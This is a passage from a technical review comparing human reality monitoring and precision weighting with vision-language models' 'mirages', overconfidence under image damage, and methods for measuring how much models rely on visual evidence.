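The difference has the same direction in all five models, but some groups contain only about 50 cases. Fang and colleagues also found captions where a small change of wording, such as replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", weakened the prior and changed the final word while the answers about the picture stayed correct. They selected these examples to show that such cases exist, so they don't show how common the cases are. These models do have a gap between perception and decision, but when they answer all the questions about the picture correctly, they usually get the word right too.

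### Outweighed evidence and discounted senses

A VLM that encodes a banana as blue but answers "yellow" is more like a person who discounts usable evidence than one with poor eyesight. A probe can read the colour almost perfectly from the model's activations, so a calibrated observer with those activations would seldom let an ordinary expectation that bananas are yellow override them. With a heavily blurred picture, by contrast, little evidence may reach the model.

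The human theory also specifies a cause: people underestimate the precision of their sight. This should reduce the influence of everything they see, at least under similar conditions. The models do not fit that prediction well. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-Janus favoured the image's answer in 91% of colour conflicts and 70% of size conflicts, while InternVL2 favoured it in 58% and 76%. Giving images too little weight in general would not by itself explain why DeepSeek-Janus follows the image less on size and InternVL2 less on colour. Weaker connections for particular kinds of content could produce these differences without any estimate of reliability. The size results are less secure, because changing the question from "bigger" to "smaller" often changed which answer the model favoured.

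Human experiments show less clearly than model experiments where evidence is lost, since a conditioned hallucination could come from noisy hearing, distrust of a good signal or an inflated prior. A brain scan can serve as a probe by showing whether the auditory cortex distinguishes two sounds that a listener confuses. But researchers have no equivalent of patching, so they cannot copy a person's brain response to a clear sound into a later moment of silence and see what the person reports.

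## Recognising that there is no evidence

When a model describes the banana in a photograph it was not given, "yellow" is a sensible answer, but the model should not claim to have seen the banana. Answering involves judging what is probably there, how sure to be, and whether the information came from the input. The log-odds sum settles only the first two of these judgements.

Evidence can also fall short in different ways. It is *weak* when the input bears on the question but barely favours one answer, *absent* when no picture arrives or the frame is blank, and *irrelevant* when the picture is clear but shows something else. For an observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the banana is yellow, the correct judgements are:

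| Input | Evidence | Probability of yellow | Basis of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph of a green banana | Weak | 82% | Prior and photograph |
| No photograph | Absent | 90% | Prior only |
| Sharp photograph of a bicycle | Irrelevant | 90% | Prior only |

The observer should be surer of yellow with no photograph than with the blurred one, which slightly favours green.

### Telling perception from imagination

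*Source monitoring* is the ability to work out where information came from. *Reality monitoring* is the part of it that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* summarises a framework developed by Marcia Johnson and colleagues, in which memories carry no label for their source, so people infer it from cues. Rich sensory detail suggests perception, and traces of deliberate mental effort suggest imagination.

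The same problem arises at the moment of experience, where researchers call it *perceptual reality monitoring*. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) explains it with the example of someone who imagines turning a couch to see if it will fit through a door. The brain reuses its perceptual system for this, because that system has already learned how objects look as they move. As a result, activity in the system could come from seeing a real couch or from imagining one. A separate system for imagination would prevent this confusion, but it would need a copy of everything the perceptual system has learned.

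Neither of Johnson's cues, detail and effort, always distinguishes imagery from perception. Imagery is usually less detailed than perception, but not always. Some mental images come to mind without effort, while paying attention to a real object takes effort. Dijkstra and her co-authors conclude that the brain needs a flexible process for weighing several cues to judge whether an experience is real.

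In experiments on this, participants who know that real pictures may appear start looking for them. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, therefore tested each person only once. Participants watched flickering noise while imagining a grating, a pattern of tilted stripes, and rated how vivid it was from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, a faint real grating gradually appeared. Its stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones for some participants and were at right angles to them for others. Participants rated their imagery again and then said whether a real grating had been on the screen.

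Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% judged the grating real when it matched their imagery, compared with 25% when it did not. In the matching condition, those who judged it real also rated their imagery higher (3.12) than those who thought they had imagined it (2.16).

If the brain kept imagery and perception apart, matching should have made no difference. An experiment from 1910 suggests that matching should have reduced "real" judgements. The psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures onto a wall where people were imagining the same objects, and all of them mistook the pictures for their own imagination. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) also cites later work in which imagining made people less sensitive to real stimuli.

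Dijkstra and Fleming's results fit a third possibility, that the brain adds the two signals and compares the total with a *reality threshold*:

strength = imagery + α × input

The experience counts as real if its strength exceeds the threshold, which is 2.5 in the simulations. Suppose α is 1, the imagery has a strength of 2.0 and the faint grating adds 1.0. The total of 3.0 exceeds the threshold. If the grating is at right angles to the imagined one, the two signals belong to different patterns and neither exceeds it. Imagery with a strength of 2.8 exceeds it without any input.

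A second experiment tested that last case by never showing a grating. The researchers recruited people until 40 usable participants had reported one anyway, out of a final sample of 339. These 40 rated their imagery on that trial as more vivid (2.80) than the others did (2.29). Since no grating was shown, they could not have been rating a real one by mistake.

In the matching condition of the first experiment, people who wrongly thought the grating was imaginary had reported more vivid imagery on the earlier trials (2.48) than those who judged it real (2.11). This fits a fixed threshold less well, because strong imagery should have helped the grating over the threshold. The ratings of those who judged it real rose to 3.12 on the last trial, so perhaps people compare an experience with their own usual imagery. But there was no such rise among those who reported a grating in the second experiment,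 so this comparison can't be the whole explanation.

Brain imaging supports the idea of a combined signal. *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues, 2025) found that people's judgements of whether something is real follow the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus. Dijkstra told Scientific American that activity there predicts whether people think something is real, even when they imagined it.

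### Source, confidence and expectation

If people could tell when imagery had influenced them, they might lower their confidence to compensate. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming tested this with 102 people and then another 111 in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (2024). Participants looked for a grating in noise while imagining the same grating, a different one or nothing. Imagining the same grating made them more willing to report one. Their criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, with no measurable change in sensitivity.

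Participants did not allow for this effect on individual trials. Doing so would have made them less confident when they reported a grating, but the levels of evidence at which they became confident shifted along with the criterion. In the second experiment they were slightly more confident in these reports, while simpler tests of confidence in the first experiment were inconclusive. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, participants correctly said that imagining the grating had made them more likely to report it, so they had some insight into the effect in general.

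Conversely, people can know that a convincing experience is not real. Lucid dreamers know this about their dreams, and people with Charles Bonnet syndrome generally know it about their hallucinations. Either certainty about what an experience contains or belief that it comes from outside can therefore occur without the other. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, likewise treat the judgement of reality as a form of self-monitoring distinct from confidence.

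In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) varied imagery and expectation separately, because imagining a grating might simply be a way of expecting one. They told 98 participants, truthfully, that a grating would appear on either 20% or 80% of the trials in a block, and asked them to imagine it in half of the blocks. Expecting a grating lowered the criterion from 0.60 to 0.25, and imagining one lowered it from 0.53 to 0.32. The effect of imagery did not measurably depend on expectation, so it seems to add to the effect of the prior.

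In log-odds terms, a person who mistakes imagery for perception counts their own imagery as evidence. This resembles the descending loop in circular inference, where an expectation is treated as sensory input. The confusion may be sensory or may arise only when people decide what to report. A general readiness to say "yes" is a less likely explanation, because imagining a different grating did not measurably change the criterion in the 2024 experiments.

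Source monitoring therefore complements precision weighting. Dolcini notes that theories of misattribution explain why someone might assign their inner speech to another person, but do not easily explain why many hallucinations are so vivid. Precision weighting can explain how an unsupported percept becomes strong, but not whether the person believes it. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome can have strong unsupported percepts without believing them. Batkovskyte and colleagues link the two theories by suggesting that source errors may arise when people misjudge the precision of different sources.

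People's judgements of whether anything was really there may also follow Bayes' rule. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that the reality threshold depends on how likely an external stimulus is. Projected pictures were rare in 1910, so Perky's participants had little reason to suspect one.

### Asking models where content came from

A VLM should be able to detect more easily than a person whether it has received a picture. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hua, Yun and Pavlick trained a simple classifier to distinguish image tokens from caption tokens as they enter the language model. It was right every time for every model they tested. They also gave 11 VLMs pictures with captions that described something else, and asked what was in one or the other. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B almost always answered from the correct source, although some smaller models often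 did not.

In three of the best models, swapping the markers that label the image and the caption made answers less accurate but did not reverse them. These models therefore recognise image content partly by the properties of its tokens. Text-only models can also track where content came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) asked models whether a word had come from the user or from themselves. Most errors about the user's words occurred when the model had misread the word.

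In both tasks, however, the answer is somewhere in the input or the conversation, so they require choosing the right source rather than noticing that no source contains the answer.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, came closer to the human experiments. They added a concept such as "dog" directly to a model's activations while it looked at a plain grey image. If h is an activation and v is the direction that represents the concept (a vector of length one), the injection is:

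new h = h + α‖h‖v

The strength α is the size of the added vector relative to the original activation. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" separate from the image. They then asked the model what it saw, whether there was an injected thought, and what the thought was.

At an injection strength of 0.2, Gemma 3 27B correctly named the injected concept as a thought, without also listing it as visible, for 35% of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one. It named the exact concept 31% of the time when asked about thoughts, but 3% of the time when given the same injections and asked only for the first word that came to mind. No other model did clearly better when asked about thoughts than in this kind of control, and LLaVA-1.5 did not follow the control's instructions.

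Stronger injections made Gemma more likely to report the concept as something it saw:

| Injection strength (α) | Concept reported as visible |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 51% |

The boundary depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, although the result looks like a reality threshold. When the researchers left out the sentence saying that thoughts were separate from the image, reports of seeing the concept rose from 23% to 65%. When they asked about the injection before asking what the model saw, it never correctly reported a thought. A stable judgement about the source should not depend on the order of the questions. Amplifying another direction in a later layer restored correct reports in 39% of trials, so the concept was still available.

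The injection site also mattered. When the researchers injected a visual version of the concept at the image tokens, Gemma reported seeing it in up to 62% of trials and almost never reported a thought. This is arguably the right answer for a VLM, which can access a picture only through those activations. With the same kind of injection, 87% of ordinary captions of real photographs mentioned the object, though none of the photographs contained it.

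These injections show that a model can report internally generated content as visual input. Mirages may arise differently, because they occur when an image is missing and no concept has been injected.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Ahmed and colleagues look for the cause of mirages in the training objective. Training lowers a model's *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer, averaged over the training examples. Their first proposition compares the best possible model with the best model that ignores images:

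loss ignoring the image − loss using the image = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the *conditional mutual information* between the answer A and the image V, given the question Q. It measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known.

Suppose a training set asks for the colour of bananas in clear photographs, and 90% of them are yellow and the rest green. The best model that ignores the photographs always gives yellow a probability of 90%. Its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 for a yellow banana and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 for a green one, so the average is:

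0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats

A model that reads the photographs perfectly has a loss of zero, so using them is worth 0.325 nats. The benefit shrinks as the usual answer becomes more common:

| Share of bananas that are yellow | Accuracy without the image | Extra loss from ignoring it (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 |

In the last row, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it, although it is wrong about every green banana. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training may favour such a model, because the language model already predicts text well before developers connect it to images. But they acknowledge that the proposition shows only that the loss cannot rule this model out, not that training will produce it.

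Many current VLMs clearly use their images, since those that Lan and colleagues tested were far more accurate with a picture than without one. But a model can read every picture perfectly and still produce mirages when it is given none. The first proposition explains why a model might neglect an image, so explaining mirages depends mostly on the second.

The second proposition starts from the observation that if every training question comes with a relevant picture, the loss never depends on what the model does with a blank or unrelated one. Two models could therefore have identical training losses and behave completely differently on such inputs.

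To predict what a model will actually do, Ahmed and colleagues need an assumption. They suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the pictures it considers likely for the question:

P(answer | question, no image) = average of P(answer | question, image) over likely images

If one kind of picture dominates, the average is close to the model's answer for the single most likely picture, so the model behaves as if it had filled in that picture. This averaging is a hypothesis about how models generalise, and Ahmed and colleagues do not derive it from the training objective.

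If the model's prior is that 90% of banana photographs show yellow bananas, averaging over the possible pictures gives yellow a probability of 90%, so averaging is not in itself a mistake. The model becomes overconfident when it treats one yellow banana as the only possible picture. Gemini 3 Pro gave varied diagnoses for missing scans, which suggests that the range of possible pictures still appears across repeated runs. Within one response, however, the first words may commit the model to a particular picture, which the rest then describes.

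A model could also give the same answers from text alone, without filling in a picture, as *Mirage Probes* proposes for some mirages. A model that learned directly from text that bananas are usually yellow would also give yellow 90%. GPT-5.1's accuracy dropped when Asadi and colleagues told it to guess, but this doesn't show that it fills in a picture when it isn't told to guess.

The claim that training never covers missing images is also a simplification. Some datasets include visual questions that can't be answered from the picture. But language models learn from text before they receive any images, and that text probably includes descriptions of pictures the model can't see, such as captions separated from their photographs. Predicting such text would actively train a model to describe missing pictures.

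### A sharp picture of the wrong thing

Precision weighting handles weak evidence well, and for a missing picture it leaves out only the admission that there was none.

Irrelevant evidence is harder to recognise. Suppose the observer estimating the distance to the neighbour's car receives a sharp photograph of a car 30 metres away. With a prior mean of 20 metres, a prior variance of 4 and a sensory standard deviation of 1 metre, the weighted average is 28 metres, with a variance of 0.8. If the photograph shows a different car, the estimate should have stayed at 20 metres, with a variance of 4. The observer would get this result by giving the photograph zero weight, but the sharpness of the photograph doesn't indicate whether it shows the right car.

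A partial weight does not solve the problem either. If the observer thinks the photograph is equally likely to show either car, there are two possibilities:

- It shows the neighbour's car, which is about 28 metres away.
- It shows another car, and the neighbour's is still about 20 metres away.

The average is 24 metres, with a variance of 18.4. A single precision weight can also produce an estimate of 24 metres, but with a variance of only 2.4. The observer would then be fairly confident in a distance that is unlikely under both possibilities. To avoid this, the observer needs a separate estimate of the probability that the photograph is relevant.

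Ahmed and colleagues' measurements on the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B cover all three kinds of poor evidence. The table shows how often the model declined to answer:

| Picture | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Correct and undamaged | 10% |
| Correct but heavily blurred | 27% |
| Black | 27% |
| Wrong picture from the same field | 21% |
| Wrong picture from another field | 29% |

The model answered most questions in every row. The rates for wrong pictures are probably too low, because the judge often gave no credit for a correct description of the picture. A second judge, which had a caption of the picture, counted mirages for 72% of the black pictures, 37% of the wrong pictures from the same field and 25% from another field. Black pictures also produced the most mirages in nine of the ten unmodified models on the main test.

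This order is hard to explain with a weight that depends only on image quality, because the sharp wrong pictures should then have misled the models most. The models seem to detect some mismatches between a picture and a question, perhaps because a sharp picture of something else gives them an alternative to describe. They are worse at detecting that a black frame shows nothing.

The unmodified Qwen model also encodes more about whether it has the correct picture than its answers suggest. Ahmed and colleagues trained linear probes to tell correct pictures from black or wrong ones, using the model's activations at the point where it selects its response. The best probe ranked a correct picture above a black or wrong one 83% of the time. As with the colour of a banana, this does not show that the model uses the information.

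Some irrelevant pictures would fool any observer. A sharp chest X-ray of the wrong patient is the expected kind of picture and may fit everything in the question. If nothing in the picture reveals the mistake, an observer needs other information to detect it, such as the patient's name on the file. Human annotators also found wrong pictures from the same field difficult. They disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to these pictures, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black pictures.

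## Measuring how much a model relies on its evidence

Some tests of how much a model relies on its evidence need only the model's answers. Others need the probabilities behind those answers, or the model's activations, which companies do not release for their commercial models.

### Taking the image away

The test that needs least access asks each question twice, with and without the image. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, did this with 24 models and 4,500 four-option questions about scenes that are rare but real, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. For open models, they calculated the *visual information gain*:

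gain = log-odds of the correct answer with the image − log-odds without it

Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 10% without the photograph of the green banana and 69% with it. The log-odds rise from −2.2 to +0.8, a gain of 3.0, which is the log Bayes factor of the sharp photograph in the earlier example. The gain is the strength of the evidence multiplied by the weight the model gives it, so a small gain could come from weak evidence or from evidence the model underweights.

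Extreme probabilities also inflate the gain. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average gain of 10.6 nats, equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 40,000, yet it often kept its text-only answer when the image contradicted it.

A second measure needs only a model's answers, so it also works for commercial models. The *prior adherence rate* is the percentage of a model's wrong answers without the image that stay the same once it has the image. It was 43% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 29% for Gemini 3 Flash and 26% for GPT-5.5. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues conclude that larger models do not reliably resist their priors better, although their overall figures show that the rate generally fell with size within each open family (from 63% to 37% in Qwen2.5-VL, for example).

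A model can also repeat its text-only answer because it misread the image, so a high rate of repeated answers does not prove that the prior overrode the visual evidence. And the text-only answer depends on the wording of the request. GPT-5.1, for example, did worse after being told to guess.

### Removing questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues use image removal to filter benchmarks, in a method called B-Clean. They run every model in a comparison without images, remove each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then test all the models on the remaining questions with images. An optional step also removes questions that a specially trained text-only model can answer, but they did not use it.

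With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the models, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after filtering:

| Benchmark | Questions removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 802 of 1,042 (77%) | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 1,486 of 2,000 (74%) | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
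| MMMU-Pro | 1,302 of 1,730 (75%) | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The swaps mean little on their own, because the new gaps are about ten questions and five questions, respectively. But GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, which is harder to explain by chance.

Lucky guesses account for much of the filtering. If three models guessed independently and at random, at least one would be correct on 49% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8³) and 58% of four-option questions. B-Clean would remove all of these questions even if their text contained no clues.

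The filter also lowers scores because it keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that tends to repeat its text-only answer can fall below chance. This probably explains GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%. The filter also removes some easy questions that the models might have answered correctly from the image.

The result depends on which models are used for filtering. Adding a fourth model that guesses at random would remove another fifth of the remaining five-option questions, and ten such models would remove 89% of the original questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise against treating the filtered scores as absolute or comparing them with scores for models not used in the filtering.

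### Making the image gradually worse

Testing a model with and without the image shows its performance only at the two extremes. Damaging the image in steps shows how performance changes in between, and the no-image result shows the level it should reach once the image is too damaged to be useful. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests each model on 133 kinds and degrees of damage and with no image.

If a model tracks the reliability of its evidence, its confidence should fall along with its accuracy. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with simulated fog. They estimated the distance to each point in 1,000 photographs and calculated how much of its light would get through:

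share of light transmitted = e^(−3.912 × distance / visibility)

At 13.8 metres, the typical distance in these scenes, 42% of an object's light gets through the fog when visibility is 62.5 metres, and 3% when visibility is 15.6 metres. After adding the fog, the researchers drew a red box around one object and asked five small open VLMs to identify it from four options.

They recorded two kinds of confidence. *Internal confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option, and *stated confidence* is the number it gives when asked how sure it is. In a separate run, they added a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". Qwen3-VL-2B produced these averages:

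| Visibility | Accuracy | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

To summarise such curves, Fauzan and Surya find the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance, and the visibility at which confidence has done the same:

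blind-spot width = log₁₀(halfway visibility for accuracy / halfway visibility for confidence)

A width of zero means accuracy and confidence fall together. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy reached its halfway point at a visibility of 12.4 metres. Its internal confidence had not reached halfway even at 1.95 metres, so the width is at least log₁₀(12.4 / 1.95) = 0.80. After accuracy reaches its halfway point, then, visibility has to fall by another factor of at least six before confidence reaches its own. Three other models had similar results. The fifth, SmolVLM2, was underconfident even on clear images, but its internal confidence fell with its accuracy.

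These models are clearly overconfident in fog, but they may still discount foggy images correctly. On a plain grey image, Qwen3-VL-2B's average internal confidence was 82%, almost the same as in the thickest fog. The options alone gave little clue to the answer, so a calibrated observer would have been less than 30% sure. Perhaps the fog removed the image's influence, as it should, and left an unjustifiably strong preference, such as a bias toward one of the answer letters. Comparing the probabilities of all four options in thick fog with those on the grey image, question by question, would show whether the foggy image still had any influence.

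The "cannot tell" option seems to reveal a better sense of reliability, but how often a model chooses it depends on the form of the question. At 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "cannot tell" for 85% of questions when it had to identify the boxed object, but for only 1% when it was asked whether the object was, for example, a dog, and could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". When "I don't know" replaced the longer wording of the option on the identification task, the model declined 53% of the time. These rates should vary less if the model has one stable estimate of the image's quality.

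A flat confidence curve is also correct if the damage removes no useful evidence. Fauzan and Surya found that the five official severities of fog in a standard set of image corruptions correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 to 55 metres. All five models stayed within five percentage points of their normal accuracy at those levels. If a benchmark tested only those levels, justified confidence could look like a failure to notice damage.

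### Average confidence and useful confidence

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) found the same gap between accuracy and stated confidence in earlier experiments. In *Know What You do Not Know*, they added noise, blur and compression to images shown to GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. On everyday questions, the models' stated confidence stayed fairly stable while their accuracy fell. All three models are now old, and the experiments used only 78 images across three tasks.

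A model's confidence can be too high on average and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. In light fog (62.5 metres), Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 98% of the time (chance is 50%). This fell to 89% at 15.6 metres and 53% at 1.95 metres, so confidence barely helped identify errors in the dense fog where a user would have needed it most.

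Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, found a similar failure with dark images. Across 19 conditions, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%. In the darkest images, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its internal confidence fell by only six percentage points. When images were less degraded, internal confidence usually ranked correct answers above wrong ones more than 90% of the time, while stated confidence often did no better than chance. However, each condition had only 100 photographs, so at 99% accuracy the ranking depends on a single wrong answer.

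Ferdous also shows why calibration error, the usual measure of whether confidence matches accuracy, can be misleading. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

Internal confidence, which is based on token probabilities, is also an imperfect measure. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cautions that averaging these probabilities over a whole response mixes confidence in the answer with how predictable the wording is. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's confidence stayed near 99.9% on questions about everyday photographs.

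Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, measure changes in confidence that accuracy misses. For each answer, they calculate the gap between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If confidence in a correct answer falls from 90% to 45% but that answer remains the model's top choice, accuracy stays the same while the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.55. Across 13 VLMs, they found that mild image damage could raise accuracy while widening this gap. But the measure penalises a model for becoming appropriately less confident about a blurred image whenever its answer is still right. To test for precision, researchers need to compare confidence with accuracy over many images at the same level of damage.

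In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) studied newer and larger models. They showed each model three example questions at a given level of damage and asked it to predict its accuracy on 100 similar ones. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and 23 of the 25 overestimated the drop. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses much more accurately, but the average loss of other models still predicted theirs slightly better.

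Kim and Moon then let 16 open models answer questions at different resolutions and measured the probability they assigned to their own answers. After adjusting for the losses that all models share, this probability still correlated with each model's own loss of accuracy at 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36). For the losses that models predicted in words, the correlation was 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero.

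Token probabilities contain some information about how badly damage affects a model, but they remain much too high when damage is severe. Most of the evidence comes from small models, and companies often do not release the probabilities needed to repeat the tests on their best models.

### Separating prior, evidence and weight

A model's confidence depends on its prior, the strength of the evidence and the weight it gives that evidence. To separate their effects, a researcher has to change one while holding the others fixed.

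The weighted sum that Barua and colleagues fitted to conflicts between images and passages suggests a simple version for images. If the passage stays the same while the image goes from blurred to clear, the prior and the passage cancel out:

image weight = change in log-odds with the passage present / change in log-odds without it

Suppose that removing the blur from an image shifts the model's log-odds that a banana is green by 2.3 when the model is given only the image, but by 1.15 when it is also given a passage stating that the banana is yellow. The image then has a weight of 1.15/2.3, or one half. In practice, a researcher would estimate the weight from many such changes together, because a ratio based on one question is very sensitive to noise.

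Changing a stated base rate shows how much weight a model gives its prior. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge whether an AI had written a text, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. This change raises the prior log-odds from −1.39 to +1.39, so a calibrated observer's log-odds should rise by 2.77 for every text. A rise of only 1.4 would mean that the model gave the base rate about half its proper weight. In five of the six model families, models gave the base rate too little weight after pretraining and too much after the training that followed.

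An image weight of one does not rule out overconfidence, so researchers also have to compare the model's confidence with its accuracy. Fauzan and Surya pooled the murkiest images in fog and in simulated water. On these images, when Qwen3-VL-2B gave an answer at least 90% confidence, it was right only 45% of the time. Its log-odds were therefore at least 2.2, but its accuracy justified only −0.2.

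### Comparing activations with and without the image

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the image's influence before the model answers. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* measures the distance between each layer's activations at the last position of the prompt with and without the image.

The method first divides questions into two groups, depending on whether removing the image changes the model's answer. In the early layers, the distance between the two sets of activations is about the same for both groups. At some layer it begins to grow faster for questions whose answers depend on the image. The paper calls this layer the *visual integration point*, and averages the distances from there to the last layer:

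total visual integration = average of (1 − cosine similarity) from the integration point onwards

For example, a model with five layers might have distances of 0.05, 0.06, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. If the integration point is the third layer, the total visual integration is 0.40.

The paper found an integration point in all 60 combinations of ten models and six datasets. It was around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20 to 22 in Gemma 3 4B, and hardly varied between datasets. On a benchmark that requires vision, the distance after this point had a correlation of 0.72 with correct answers in Qwen, compared with 0.15 for the distance before it. The boundary was less sharp in Gemma, where the distance before the point already had a correlation of 0.47.

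Part of this pattern follows from the method. The last layers determine the answer, so their activations should differ more on questions whose answers change. The researchers also chose each integration point by eye for their main analysis, although they describe an automatic alternative.

A large distance shows that the image changed the model's processing, but the change need not be useful. For example, a photograph of a bicycle could shift the activations on a question about a banana. The paper interprets a small distance as a strong prior, but it can also mean that the image agrees with the prior, as may happen with a photograph of a yellow banana.

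*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) describes a score that is closer to an estimate of image quality. It converts each image token in the last layer into probabilities over the model's vocabulary and calculates the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many words:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

A token split evenly between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and one that points to a single word has an entropy of zero. The average entropy over all image tokens rose when the researchers disturbed the images, significantly so in most cases. The score could therefore be used to detect damage to an image, but it does not depend on the question, so a blurred background might raise it even if the banana is clear.

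### Checking the image before the model answers

Miah and colleagues try to measure how relevant an image is to the question. Their method uses CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, so it works even with models whose activations are private. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, the method compares every patch of the image with the question and averages the ten best matches. If the image is relevant, the match should improve in the later layers.

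The method combines four numbers into an alignment score:

score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final match compares the whole image with the question, and the late match is the average patch score in the second half of the layers. The gain is the late average minus the early average, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If these four measures have illustrative values of 0.30, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01, in that order, the score is 0.213. An unrelated image with values of 0.10, 0.12, 0.01 and 0 would score 0.082. The system does not pass on images that score below a threshold.

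With this threshold and a check for blank images, the method correctly sorted 83.5% of image–question pairs as related, unrelated or blank. It let through 10% of the unsuitable images, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 alone answered from 76% of them.

The layer-by-layer comparison in text-conditioned layer-wise internal alignment did not help tell related images from unrelated ones. CLIP's final match alone ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time, and the full score did so 81% of the time. When the mismatched image was a chest X-ray from a different question about chest X-rays, the method's ranking was no better than chance. Even a perfect score would show only that the image is relevant, since the VLM could still ignore it.

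Judging by the published figures, the method also rejected many suitable images. Errors made up 16.5% of all pairs, and unsuitable images that the method accepted made up 7.5%. Most of the remaining 9% must be suitable images that it rejected, because it rarely misclassified blank ones. Suitable images were a quarter of the test set, so the method may have rejected up to 36% of them.

### Poor discrimination or readiness to answer

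Signal detection theory can show whether a system that answers fewer bad questions has become more discerning or just more cautious. An attempt to answer counts as a hit if the image is valid and as a false alarm if it is invalid. The formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are the same as for human listeners, and a negative c means that the model tends to answer.

Models A and B below are invented. Both answer questions about 80% of invalid images, so they have the same mirage rate. The third row uses the rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured for the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with black pictures as the invalid images. The last column shows the percentages of valid and invalid images that each model would answer questions about if its criterion were neutral (c = 0) and its sensitivity unchanged.

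| Model | Valid images answered | Invalid images answered | d′ | c | Answered at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 0.2 | −0.9 | 54% valid, 46% invalid |
| B | 99.8% | 80% | 2.0 | −1.9 | 85% valid, 15% invalid |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90% | 73% | 0.7 | −0.9 | 63% valid, 37% invalid |

Model B can tell the images apart but answers too readily, so an instruction to be more careful could remove most of its mirages. The same instruction would make Model A refuse valid and invalid images almost equally often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is closer to Model A. Making it more cautious would halve the number of black images it answers, but it would then decline more than a third of the valid ones.

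*AgentAbstain* (2026) used these measures on AI agents that had to decide whether to carry out a task or decline it. A newer DeepSeek model was more likely to act than its predecessor, but hardly any better at telling which tasks to carry out (d′ of 1.32 compared with 1.27). GPT-5.5 was also more likely to act than GPT-5.4, but its d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78. Accuracy can hide the difference between acting more often and judging better when to act. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) makes this point about models that look for unsafe buildings: if most cases in a test are positive, a model can score higher just by answering "yes" more often.

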